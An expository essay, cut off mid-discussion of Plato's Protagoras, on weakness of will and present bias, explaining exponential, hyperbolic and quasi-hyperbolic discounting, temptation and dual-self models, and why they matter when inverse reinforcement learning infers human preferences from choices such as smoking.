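# Weakness of Will and Present Bias as Changing Weights on Short-Term and Long-Term Rewards

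## What weakness of will and present bias are, and why they matter for learning preferences

Weakness of will, which philosophers also call akrasia, is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Present bias, a term from behavioural economics, is the extra weight that people put on whatever is immediate. It is one explanation of why they plan to do one thing and then do another when the moment comes. In models that use present bias, a person's set of rewards stays the same, but the weight on near rewards relative to distant ones changes as the near ones approach.

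Many people smoke every day, wish to quit and regret smoking. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) used a national household survey to estimate that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) analysed a 2014 survey of smokers. Asked whether they would start again if they had it to do over, 71.5% said no, about 8% said yes, and the rest did not know. The figures on wanting to quit are probably the better guide to whether smokers think they should leave the next cigarette alone, because someone can regret having started and still think that quitting now would be too miserable to be worth it. Some smokers seem content, since 13.4% of the 2014 sample had no desire to quit.

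Suppose a computer system observes only what these people buy. The contented smoker and the regretful one may buy the same packs on the same days, and the system could learn to predict both perfectly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the regretful smoker to show that a system can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about what the person values. The usual methods treat any departure from a person's best option as random error. Random errors cancel out over many observations, but a systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction every time. If a smoker gives in every day, a longer record only makes the wrong conclusion look better supported.

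### Acting against one's better judgement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out Donald Davidson's 1970 definition. A person acts weakly if they intentionally do one thing while believing that an alternative is open to them and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. The smoker fits this definition if they light the cigarette on purpose while thinking that they could leave it in the packet and that doing so would be better. Because the judgment must take everything into account, someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, shows no weakness if they think the mousse is the better dessert overall.

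Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Weakness of Will*, explains that strict, or "clear-eyed", akrasia requires the person to hold the better judgement at the moment of acting, since otherwise they may simply have changed their mind. The philosopher Richard Holton instead defines weakness of will as unreasonably going back on a resolution made in order to withstand temptation. Suppose a smoker resolves on Sunday to quit, but by Monday evening thinks one more week will do no harm. On Holton's account this smoker is weak-willed, even though they never acted against the judgement they held at the time. Models with shifting weights describe this smoker easily, because the ranking of options changes in these models. It is much less obvious that they describe a smoker who lights up while still thinking it a mistake.

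Some philosophers have denied that clear-eyed akrasia, or freely and knowingly acting against one's better judgement, ever happens. R. M. Hare held that sincerely accepting "I ought to do this now" involves doing it, if one is able to. If he is right, people's choices always reveal what they judge best, provided they are able to act on it. A smoker who claims to think quitting is better must then be either unable to stop or merely repeating what other people think. Most philosophers now accept that people can act against their better judgement, and so that choices don't always reveal what a person judges best.

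### Rewards and the weights on them

We can state the idea of changing weights exactly with two functions. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it when it occurs (economists usually say "utility"). A discount function, d(t), gives the weight the person now puts on a reward t periods away, with d(0) = 1. The value of a plan is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its weight. In the classical economic model, which Cohen, Ericson and colleagues describe in *Measuring Time Preferences*, the weight is δ^t, where δ is a fixed number, so each further period of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. Economists call this exponential discounting.

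Real choices often break this pattern. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. After 30 days, with nothing else changed, the later choice is also between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and the person who meant to wait takes the $100, a switch called a preference reversal.

Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. Today the comparison is between 100 and 110δ. For the distant pair it is between 100δ^30 and 110δ^31, and dividing both by δ^30 gives today's comparison again, so anyone who takes the $100 in one case also takes it in the other. Evans and colleagues use a hyperbolic discount function for the example, which gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1+t). Tomorrow's $110 is then worth $55 today, so the person prefers the immediate $100. A month ahead, the $100 is worth about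 $3.23 and the $110 about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. These weights are far too steep to describe anyone's attitude to money, and serve only to make the arithmetic plain. The reversal comes from the shape of the curve, because one extra day of waiting removes half the value of a reward if the wait starts now but only about 3% if it starts in a month.

The $100 and $110 are best read as standing for things enjoyed on the day. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, stress that the theory concerns when people feel enjoyment, not when they receive money. They quote the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that someone free to borrow and lend should compare sums of money at the going rate of interest, however impatient they are for pleasure. Ericson and Laibson's own example shows the same pattern with food instead of money.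 A person picks ice cream over kale for today, but kale over ice cream when choosing for tomorrow.

Ericson and Laibson also object to the word "bias", because it prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. They prefer "present focus" for the general tendency to choose an immediate pleasure that one would pass up if the consequences of every option were delayed equally. Present bias, in the narrower sense, is one explanation of that tendency, and economists most often model it by multiplying the value of everything later than now by a single factor β below 1. Another explanation is that the person offered $100 in hand may doubt that tomorrow's payment will arrive, but find the two payments a month off about equally doubtful. Or the sight of ice cream may make abstaining unpleasant in a way that choosing for next week does not, in which case the person's preferences could be consistent over time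 even though their choices are not. A reversal is therefore fairly weak evidence of changing weights until an observer has accounted for these other explanations.

People who foresee their reversals sometimes act to prevent them. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, define a commitment device as an arrangement that someone enters into to help carry out their own plans. In the stricter sense that matters here, it restricts or penalises the person's own later choices. They call a commitment "hard" if breaking it brings an actual penalty and "soft" if the consequences are only psychological. Ericson and Laibson's example of a commitment device is a smoker flushing her cigarettes down the toilet. They don't count a general burning a bridge behind the army to show the enemy that it won't retreat, because the general is trying to influence somebody else.

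The flushed cigarettes are strong evidence that the smoker wants to quit, because a contented smoker has no reason to destroy a packet they paid for. But Ericson and Laibson note that pure commitment is rare in markets and that people will usually pay little for it, so a smoker who never flushes any cigarettes may still want to quit.

A person's considered preferences are those they would endorse on reflection. These may not be the same as the preferences they have when planning ahead, such as a smoker's wish to quit. A smoker planning a month ahead does not have to sit through the craving while making the plan, and it is not clear that their weighting of short-term and long-term rewards should take priority just because they are calmer at that point. Ericson and Laibson list which standard is right for judging such trade-offs as an open question in the field.

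### Inferring rewards from choices

Computer scientists usually want to learn preferences from behaviour because AI systems need to act in line with what people want, and people find it hard to write that down (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*). Economists had the same problem earlier, since they wanted to know what consumers value but could mostly see only what consumers did.

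1. Assume a behavioural model, that is, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour.
2. Take a candidate reward function and work out how likely the model makes the choices that the person actually made.
3. Repeat this for other candidates, and keep the rewards under which the observed choices are most likely. A Bayesian version starts from a prior probability for each candidate and ends with a revised one.

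The most common behavioural model is the softmax rule, in which a person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(αV). V is the action's expected value to the person, including later consequences. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows, they come closer to always picking the best option.

The same choices can imply different preferences, depending on how an observer assumes people weigh later rewards. Suppose that a smoker is offered a cigarette every evening and accepts nine times in ten. With α set to 1, those odds mean that smoking beats abstaining by about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9. An observer who assumes that the smoker gives later rewards their full weight might conclude that the cigarette is worth 5 and the health lost by smoking it is worth 2.8. If another observer assumes that the smoker gives half weight to everything later than tonight, a cigarette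 worth 5 and health worth 5.6 fit the choices equally well, because half of 5.6 is 2.8. The observers therefore disagree about whether the smoker values the cigarette more than the health, even though they make the same prediction for tonight. Their predictions would differ for a binding choice, made today, about an evening next month. Under full weights, the smoker still takes the cigarette 90% of the time. Under half weights, both rewards are halved, to 2.5 for the cigarette and 2.8 for the health, and the smoker takes the cigarette only about 43% of the time. Choices made in advance can therefore help distinguish the two models, although there are theorems that limit what any record of choices can show.

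Economists have met this difficulty with real smokers. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) found that cigarette consumption fell after American states enacted tax rises but before the rises took effect, so smokers do look ahead. This fits Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which smokers weigh the future consistently and smoke because the pleasure outweighs the drawbacks for them. But Gruber and Köszegi also built a version of the theory in which smokers discount inconsistently over time, and they could not tell from their data which version was right. The two versions lead to very different advice for governments. If smokers are consistent, the tax should cover only the harm they do to others. If they are inconsistent, it should also take account of the harm they do to themselves, which Gruber and Köszegi put at around $30 a pack, about 100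 times the estimated harm to others. In their simulations, even a modest inconsistency could raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

Economists call this kind of inference structural estimation, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two fields, which began more than a decade apart. Economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a large cut in Danish car taxes, while computer scientists mainly want a reward function to train a machine. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of the app's recommended routes by 16–24%.

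Despite these differences, economics and machine learning have converged on the same softmax rule, though they explain its randomness differently. Economists assume that people always choose what is best for them, but that their choices look random because the observer cannot see everything that affects them on the day. If these hidden influences have a type 1 extreme value distribution, the softmax formula follows exactly. In the machine-learning account, the randomness is part of the behaviour, and the formula comes from adding a bonus for varied behaviour to the rewards.

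The framework that Rawat and Rust describe also assumes that people discount the future exponentially, by a constant factor per period. It therefore cannot properly represent the regretful smoker. An observer who uses it must either conclude that the smoker prefers smoking or attribute the lapses to chance, which is a poor explanation for something that happens every day. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who optimise imperfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation of IRL, though they are concerned with people who are still learning how to get what they want.

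One remedy is to change the first step and assume a behavioural model in which the weights on near and distant rewards shift over time. For this to work, one reward function with changing weights must describe a weak-willed person better than cravings, false beliefs or a real change of values do. An observer must also be able to recover the person's considered preferences from that description. Even a correct model of the smoker would include at least two weightings, one from a month before the choice and one from the moment when the packet is open, and the observer would still need a reason to treat either as the smoker's own.

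## Models in which the weights on rewards change with delay

A single discount function can produce both of the smoker's weightings, the one from a month before the choice and the one from when the packet is open. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period and gives the satisfaction on each date t a weight λ(t − τ), where τ is the present date. As time passes, only the weights change, because every date gets closer.

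Weights can cause reversals only if they depend on a reward's delay, which Strotz distinguished from its calendar date. Someone may care especially about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is their birthday, or they may care about it more and more as the day approaches. The birthday matters equally whether they plan in January or in August, so it gives them no reason to change their plan. Weights can vary across the calendar in any pattern without causing a reversal, as long as the person applies the same pattern whenever they plan.

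### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting, d(t) = δ^t, was the standard model for much of the twentieth century. Ericson and Laibson credit it to Frank Ramsey (1928) and Paul Samuelson (1937).

Hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), grew out of work in psychology by Richard Herrnstein in the 1960s and George Ainslie in the 1970s. The number k sets how steeply the weights fall. At delay t they fall at a proportional rate of k/(1 + kt), which is k at zero delay and shrinks towards zero as the delay grows.

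Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the present a weight of 1 and a period t steps away a weight of βδ^t. When β = 1, this is exponential discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the model in 1968 to describe generations, with β representing how much people living now care about all their descendants relative to themselves. David Laibson applied it to a single person in 1997. Ericson and Laibson report that estimates of β are typically well below 1 and estimates of δ are close to 1.

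The following weights are for illustration only.

| Delay in periods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.95 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic weights both produce preference reversals, but at different times. In an example from *Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025), an investment manager who discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.5 per year, chooses between $1,000 and $1,200 a year later. If the $1,000 is available today, the $1,200 has a discounted value of only $800, and the manager takes the smaller sum. If the payments are five and six years away, their discounted values are about $286 and $300, and the manager prefers to wait. Both are worth $400 when the first payment is three years away,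 so the manager abandons the plan to wait once that payment is less than three years away, before any money is due.

A quasi-hyperbolic person never changes their mind so early. As long as both rewards are in the future, β multiplies both and cancels out, leaving ordinary exponential discounting. Wheeler's second example has β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 per month. The person prefers $120 in 13 months to $100 in 12, and still prefers the $120 when the $100 is one month away (about $76 against $67). They switch only when the $100 is available immediately. An observer could therefore tell the two functions apart by offering the same pair of rewards at several delays, if it were clear how long "now" lasts. Ericson and Laibson list the length of "now" as an open question too.

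### Why only exponential weights keep plans stable

Suppose that a person compares two plans today, and would also like to know how the plans would have compared n periods earlier. Seen from that earlier date, every delay t becomes t + n. The ranking is sure to be the same, whatever the plans contain, only if the shift multiplies every weight by the same number c:

d(t + n) = c × d(t) for every t.

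Multiplying both totals by a common factor c does not change which is larger. Setting t = 0, where the weight is 1, gives c = d(n), so d(t + n) = d(t) × d(n). With n = 1, each weight is the previous one multiplied by d(1). The weights are therefore 1, d(1), d(1)², d(1)³ and so on, which is exponential discounting with δ = d(1).

Hyperbolic weights fail this test. With d(t) = 1/(1 + t), the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Delaying every reward by one more period changes the weights to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. This multiplies them by 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, so the nearest reward loses the largest share of its weight. Whenever two of these factors differ, the preference between some pair of rewards will reverse, as it did between the $100 and $110 under these weights.

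*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) states the general result and credits a proof to Strotz, who called exponential discounting "the harmony case".

Strotz saw no natural reason for anyone to discount in this way. He guessed that most people are born with weights that favour the near future too strongly, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if their weights were exponential. This training sometimes changes their tastes permanently, but sometimes it only hides them, and the original weights still lead to "splurges, binges, and extravagances". Strotz offered no test of this. If he was right, someone inferring preferences from choices cannot conclude from a long run of consistent behaviour that the underlying weights are exponential.

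### Two kinds of reward with different discount rates

A discount function like Strotz's treats all rewards alike, so that a cigarette and a healthy lung lose value with delay at the same rate. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, drops this assumption. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment, divides what a person gets at each turn into a long-term reward, Rl, and a short-term reward, Rs. At turn t the person tries to maximise the sum, over all delays τ from zero upwards, of

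γl^τ × Rl(t + τ) + γs^τ × Rs(t + τ), where 0 < γs < γl ≤ 1.

Each kind of reward has an ordinary exponential discount, but the value of the short-term kind falls much faster with delay. Armstrong has in mind rewards such as food, drugs and sex, which attract people strongly when close but hardly at all from a distance.

At delay τ, a unit of short-term reward has (γs/γl)^τ times the weight of a unit of long-term reward. If γl = 0.95 and γs = 0.5, the ratio γs/γl is about 0.53. The two kinds of reward have equal weight when there is no delay, but at a delay of three turns the short-term kind has only about 15% of the weight of the long-term kind.

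Suppose that a treat gives 10 units of short-term reward and takes away 8 units of long-term reward two turns later. From three turns ahead, the pleasure is worth 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25. The loss is five turns away and counts for 8 × 0.95⁵, or about 6.2, so the person plans to refuse. One turn ahead, they still plan to refuse, because the pleasure is worth 5 and the loss counts for 6.9. When the treat is available, the pleasure is worth the full 10 and the loss counts for only 7.2. The person takes the treat and then, as Armstrong puts it, presumably berates themselves for a lack of self-discipline.

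Neither discount rate would cause this by itself, since each is exponential, but together they amount to one non-exponential weighting. Suppose that something gives a fraction w of its reward in long-term form and the rest in short-term form, all at the same moment. Its weight at delay τ is

d(τ) = w × γl^τ + (1 − w) × γs^τ.

With w = 1/2 and the same two rates, the weights run 1, 0.73, 0.58, 0.49, 0.44. The second is 73% of the first, the third 79% of the second, the fourth 85% of the third, and the percentage goes on rising towards 95%. This is the pattern of a hyperbola, with a steep fall at first and a gentler one later. Any average of two different exponentials behaves like this. (Doubt about whether a promised reward will ever arrive can produce the same kind of average, without any weakness of will.)

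Armstrong's model still differs from plain hyperbolic discounting because w varies from one thing to another. Two purely short-term pleasures always lose value at the same rate, so the agent never reverses a choice between them. The same is true of two purely long-term benefits. A reversal requires options that mix the two kinds in different proportions or at different times. This fits the ordinary idea that people are weak-willed about particular things, such as cigarettes, and quite steady about others.

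Under this model, an observer also has more to find out. When all rewards arrive immediately, both kinds have weight 1, and the observer cannot tell them apart. Only choices about delayed rewards can show how much of a cigarette's appeal is short-term. Armstrong notes that the model can also be read as describing a person made up of subagents, including a greedy one that pursues the short-term reward, and suggests ways to resolve the conflict.

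### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

A discount function determines how a person ranks plans at a given moment, but what the person does also depends on what they expect to do later. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a decision about a gym.

A person at the door of a gym can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for a reward of 0. After buying, they can exercise, for a reward of −16, or go home. If they exercise, they get benefits worth 30 at the next step. The weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t), so a reward one step away is multiplied by 1/2 and a reward two steps away by 1/3.

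At the door, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is more than going straight home (0) or buying a membership without using it (−1). Inside the gym, the effort is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is worth 0, so the person who wanted to exercise at the door now prefers to go home.

A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. A naive agent recalculates the best plan at each step and takes the plan's first action, without noticing that it may not carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will actually do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.

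| Agent | At the door | Inside the gym | Value as judged at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | buys | exercises | 1 |
| Sophisticated | goes home | never gets there | 0 |
| Naive | buys | goes home | −1 |

These agents have identical rewards and weights, but only the naive one visibly breaks a plan. The resolute agent behaves like a patient exponential discounter, and the sophisticated agent behaves like an impatient one. In this example, exponential discounters buy a membership and exercise if δ is above about 0.59 and go home if it is below, so none of them buys a membership and then leaves. An observer who assumes exponential discounting will therefore struggle to explain the naive agent's behavior. The sophisticated agent's behavior fits that assumption, so the observer will wrongly conclude that this agent cares little about getting fit.

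With exponential discounting, all three agents would do the same thing. At the door, the full plan is worth −1 + δ × (−16 + 30δ), where the expression in brackets is the value of exercising once inside. If the full plan is worth more than 0 at the door, the expression in brackets must be positive, so the person will still want to exercise once inside. Skalse and Abate prove the general result that, under exponential discounting, a policy is optimal exactly when it is resolute, naive and sophisticated.

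The word "optimal" is unambiguous in the classical model but ambiguous outside it. It can mean best as judged at the start, best as judged at each moment, or best given what one will in fact do next. With shifting weights, these three meanings can require different behaviour, so an observer who assumes only that a person "optimises" can't tell which behaviour to expect. Skalse and Abate don't try to settle which of the three fits people best.

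Two complications arise when these agents are used as behavioural models. First, a resolute agent may have to keep track of time, since what it does in a given situation can depend on how long ago it made its plan. Second, sophisticated behaviour is not always unique. If a person will be indifferent between two actions tomorrow, they may still care today which one they will take, so today's best choice can depend on how they expect to break the tie. Skalse and Abate avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the agent chooses among equally good actions with equal probability.

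The exact shape of the weights matters less in the gym example. With quasi-hyperbolic weights of β = 1/2 and δ = 1, exercising is again worth −16 + 15 = −1 inside the gym, and the full plan is again worth more than 0 at the door (6 instead of 1). All three agents behave as before, so an observer could not tell from their behavior which discount function they had.

People may also be partly naive. Ericson and Laibson describe a person who knows they will be biased later but underestimates how much, so the future β they expect lies between the true β and 1. A small error can be enough to make them act like a fully naive person. If the true β is 0.5 and they expect 0.6, they predict that exercising will be worth −16 + 18 = 2 when the time comes, so they buy the membership, but then they go home instead of exercising.

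A sophisticated agent has a use for commitment devices. Suppose the gym takes a deposit of 2 and keeps it if the agent leaves without exercising. Once the agent is inside, leaving is worth −2 and exercising −1, so it exercises. The sophisticated agent foresees this and buys the membership. The naive and resolute agents would pay nothing for such an arrangement, because both expect to exercise anyway. Strotz called the use of such devices "precommitment", and he called choosing the best plan that one will actually follow "consistent planning". He thought people don't precommit more often mainly because of uncertainty, since they also value being able to respond to new tastes and opportunities.

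Foreseeing one's own present bias can make the outcome worse. Take a person with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 who owns a bottle of wine that will give a pleasure of 4 if they drink it this year, 7 next year, 12 the year after and 20 in the fourth year. A naive owner waits in the first two years, expecting to hold out for the 20, but drinks the wine in the third because 12 is more than half of 20. A sophisticated owner knows they would drink it in year three, so in year two they would compare 7 with half of 12 and drink it then. In year one they therefore compare 4 with half of 7 and drink it immediately. They get 4 instead of the naive owner's 12, and look far more impatient to an observer even though they understand themselves better.

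Ainslie proposed that people can stay resolute even as their weights on rewards shift, by making what he called a private side bet. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) explain the idea in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* with the example of a dieter. One doughnut makes no real difference to the dieter's body weight. But if the dieter believes that a single lapse will wreck the whole diet, the expected consequence of eating this doughnut is the weight gain from a lifetime of doughnuts.

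Hyperbolic weights make such bundling effective. With weights of 1/(1 + t) per day, a person takes 6 today over 10 tomorrow, because tomorrow's 10 is worth only 5 today. Suppose that the same choice will come up every second day, five times in all, and that the person treats today's decision as settling all five. Always taking the smaller reward is worth about 10.7 and always waiting is worth about 11.4, so they wait, even today. Bundling would change nothing for an exponential discounter, who already ranks all five pairs the same way. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, developed the hyperbolic account of self-control further. If this account is right, someone whose weights are far from exponential may still behave resolutely for as long as they believe that one lapse would lead to others.

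### Models in which the weights stay fixed

People can also make plans, break them and pay for commitment without any change in their weights on rewards. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a person who prefers a vegetarian lunch in the morning and craves a hamburger at midday. In their model, the person cares about what is on the menu as well as what they eat, because turning down something tempting is unpleasant.

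In the model, u(x) is the value of option x when it is the only thing available, and v(x) measures how tempting it is. The person values a menu A at

U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

At midday they choose the dish with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between judgement and craving. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one they choose.

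Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 3. On a menu with both, u + v is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 7 for the hamburger. The person eats the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger takes self-control, which lowers the value of the menu by 3, to 7. A restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish is worth 10, and one that serves only hamburgers is worth 4. If the craving for the hamburger is stronger, with v = 8, its u + v rises to 12 and the person eats it. The full menu is then worth 12 − 8 = 4, the same as a menu with only hamburgers.

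The person with the stronger craving will choose the vegetarian restaurant in the morning if they can, and eat the hamburger at midday if they can't. Their u and v stay the same all day, even though this looks like a preference reversal. In the morning they were choosing between menus, and they would already have agreed that giving in would be best if both dishes were available. The person with the weaker craving exercises self-control, which Strotz's model doesn't include. Gul and Pesendorfer obtain Strotz's behaviour as the limiting case in which self-control lowers utility so much that people always give in.

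Shefrin and Thaler describe a conflict between two parts of one person. A "doer" in each period cares only about consuming as much as possible in that period. Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all future income and spend everything. A "planner", who consumes nothing, cares about how well all the doers fare over a lifetime. The working paper became a 1981 article, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) discussed the model among Thaler's contributions in its background to that year's economics prize.

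The planner can restrain a doer in two ways. It can impose rules, such as a pension plan or a ban on borrowing, that limit what the doer can spend. It can also make spending less enjoyable, which Shefrin and Thaler suggest thinking of as guilt. Rules are less flexible than guilt, which leaves the doer free to respond to circumstances, but guilt spoils some of the pleasure in everything the doer consumes. In Shefrin and Thaler's account, a rule against borrowing may explain why many students turn down subsidised loans at 3% interest, even though they could profit by putting the money in a savings account. But a sophisticated person with shifting weights might also refuse the loan, to avoid having the cash within reach.

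Shefrin and Thaler thought Strotz's model left out the internal struggle. As they read it, the model has a succession of doers, each with some concern for later ones, but no planner. The conflict in Strotz's model is between a person's preferences at different times, while the conflict in theirs occurs at a single moment.

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, put this into a form that is easier to calculate with. A patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which enjoys the same things but cares only about the present period. In each period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to exert, which changes what the short-run self wants but lowers the reward to both. The short-run self then acts. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the outcome is the same as if one person with exponential discounting maximised the sum of their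 rewards minus the loss from self-control.

The short-run self is indifferent to decisions about later periods, so the long-run self can make them with almost no effort. People therefore plan patiently and want to commit themselves. In the saving version of the model, a person who withdraws spending money from the bank some time before reaching the shops saves as much as if self-control took no effort. If they unexpectedly receive a small sum in cash, they spend all of it. But a sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic person would also ration their cash if they visited the bank the day before, because β applies equally to everything they could buy with it later. The trip to the bank is therefore poor evidence for either model.

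The dual-self model also has a problem with how long "now" lasts. If the short-run self cares only about the current period, a cake that arrives one period later does not tempt it at all, so the model's predictions depend heavily on where one period ends and the next begins. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, call this sensitivity excessive and show that it disappears if the short-run self looks some way ahead. In a related paper, they fitted a version of the model to data on choices involving risk and delay, and found that a one-day horizon for the short-run self explained most of those choices.

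### Behaviour that would tell the models apart

Spending decisions alone may not show whether a person's weights shift or the person is tempted. *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002) gives a case in which both lead to the same consumption. Suppose a person divides their wealth between consumption today, c₁, and consumption later, c₂, and today's consumption tempts them with strength λ. They maximise (1 + λ)u(c₁) + u(c₂). Dividing by 1 + λ gives u(c₁) + u(c₂)/(1 + λ), which is what a quasi-hyperbolic person with β = 1/(1 + λ) and δ = 1 would maximise. For example, a temptation of strength 1 leads to the same choices as a β of one half. The tempted person and the quasi-hyperbolic person also make the same choices if they can bind themselves in advance, since both then maximise u(c₁) + u(c₂).

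The two models differ on whether people value limits that don't change their choices. The weakly tempted diner eats the vegetarian dish whether or not hamburgers are available, but would give up as much as 3 units of value to have hamburgers taken off the menu. A person with shifting weights who knows that they will choose the vegetarian dish has no reason to give up anything. Ericson and Laibson treat this as the key difference, since present-biased people will give something up for commitment only if it changes their choices.

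A larger example is a compulsory pension scheme that takes a little of a young worker's pay and returns it in old age without interest. Suppose the worker already saves more than this by choice. If the worker's weights shift, the scheme does not help them commit, because they can offset it by saving less themselves, and they lose the interest. If the worker is fighting temptation, the scheme reduces the most they could spend today. This makes temptation easier to resist, which is worth more than the lost interest when interest rates are low enough.

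Gul and Pesendorfer also cite the assets people own as evidence for the temptation model. In a simple model with shifting weights, nobody who holds cash pays extra for an asset that is hard to sell, since they can overspend the cash and the asset restrains them only after the cash runs out. But people with houses and retirement accounts also have bank accounts, as the temptation model allows. I think most economists would agree that this is weak evidence, because people also buy houses to live in and keep cash for unexpected bills, and the simple model leaves out both motives.

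The models also differ on whether an option that nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. It can if, as Fudenberg and Levine propose, self-control becomes disproportionately harder as a person needs more of it. Suppose that fruit gives no immediate pleasure and a later benefit of 10, a biscuit gives 2 now and 3 later, and a cake gives 4 now and −5 later. Suppose also that self-control lowers an option's value by the square of the immediate pleasure forgone. With only fruit and biscuits on offer, fruit is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the biscuit 5, so the person takes the fruit. If the cake is added, fruit is worth 10 − 16 = −6, the biscuit 5 − 4 = 1, and the cake −1, so the person takes the biscuit. This switch can't happen with shifting weights or Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, because in both the comparison between fruit and biscuit doesn't depend on what else is available.

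Fudenberg and Levine based this assumption on experiments in which people found temptation harder to resist when their minds were busy with another task. A model with shifting weights could fit that result only if β varied with the person's state of mind.

Someone who pays for a limit that seems to make no difference may instead be guarding against a chance of giving in. *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) studies a version of Strotz's model in which people are unsure which temptation will strike, and finds an unexpected connection between it and a generalised form of Gul and Pesendorfer's model. The lunch example suggests why the two are hard to tell apart. The weakly tempted diner values the full menu at 7, halfway between the vegetarian dish alone and the hamburger alone. So does a diner who never struggles but has an even chance of giving in. In the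 morning, both will pay the same to remove the hamburger from the menu. At midday, the first always eats the vegetarian dish and the second does so half the time, which an observer would soon notice. If the second diner's chance of giving in were only one in twenty, the observer might have to watch dozens of lunches before seeing a hamburger eaten.

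## Philosophical arguments about whether weakness of will is a change of weights

In a model with shifting weights, a person always does whatever has the highest weighted total at the time. Suppose a smoker values a cigarette at 5 when she smokes it and the health it takes from her later at 8, and gives half weight to anything in the future. On Sunday, Monday evening's cigarette and the lost health are both in the future, so she values them at 2.5 and 4 and plans to abstain. On Monday evening the cigarette counts for the full 5 and the lost health still for only 4, so she smokes. If the weighted total is also her judgement of what is best, she has changed her mind and is not acting against her current judgement. Clear-eyed akrasia, in which she lights the cigarette while still thinking it a mistake, therefore cannot happen in this model.

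Making the smoker sophisticated does not make her akratic. She then knows on Sunday that she will smoke on Monday, and may regret it in advance, but on Monday her total still favours smoking. The randomness in the softmax rule sometimes leads her to choose the option with the lower total, but only by accident, whereas an akratic person smokes on purpose.

Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, traces the gap to an assumption that economists made long before they studied present bias. In revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, people's choices are their preferences, and people choose what is best for them. This makes weakness of will impossible by definition. Adding hyperbolic discounting lets preferences change over time, but an economist can still assume that each choice is best for the person making it. Not all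 economists assume this, since Gruber and Köszegi's higher cigarette tax makes sense only if some smokers' choices are bad for them by their own standards.

### Error and ignorance

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does what is worse. He is replying to people who claim that they knew what was best but were "overcome by pleasure". He points out that they call some pleasures bad only because of what comes later, such as disease or poverty, and call surgery and military service good only because of later benefits. On this view, good and bad are just pleasure and pain, added up over time. Someone who is "overcome by pleasure" must then be accepting a larger evil for the sake of a smaller good. Socrates thinks it absurd that anyone would do this knowingly, so he concludes that the person must have misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain.

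Socrates compares the mistake to an error of eyesight. Just as an object looks larger from nearby than from far away, a pleasure seems larger when it is close in time. He says people need an art of measurement, which would show them a pleasure's true size whatever its distance.

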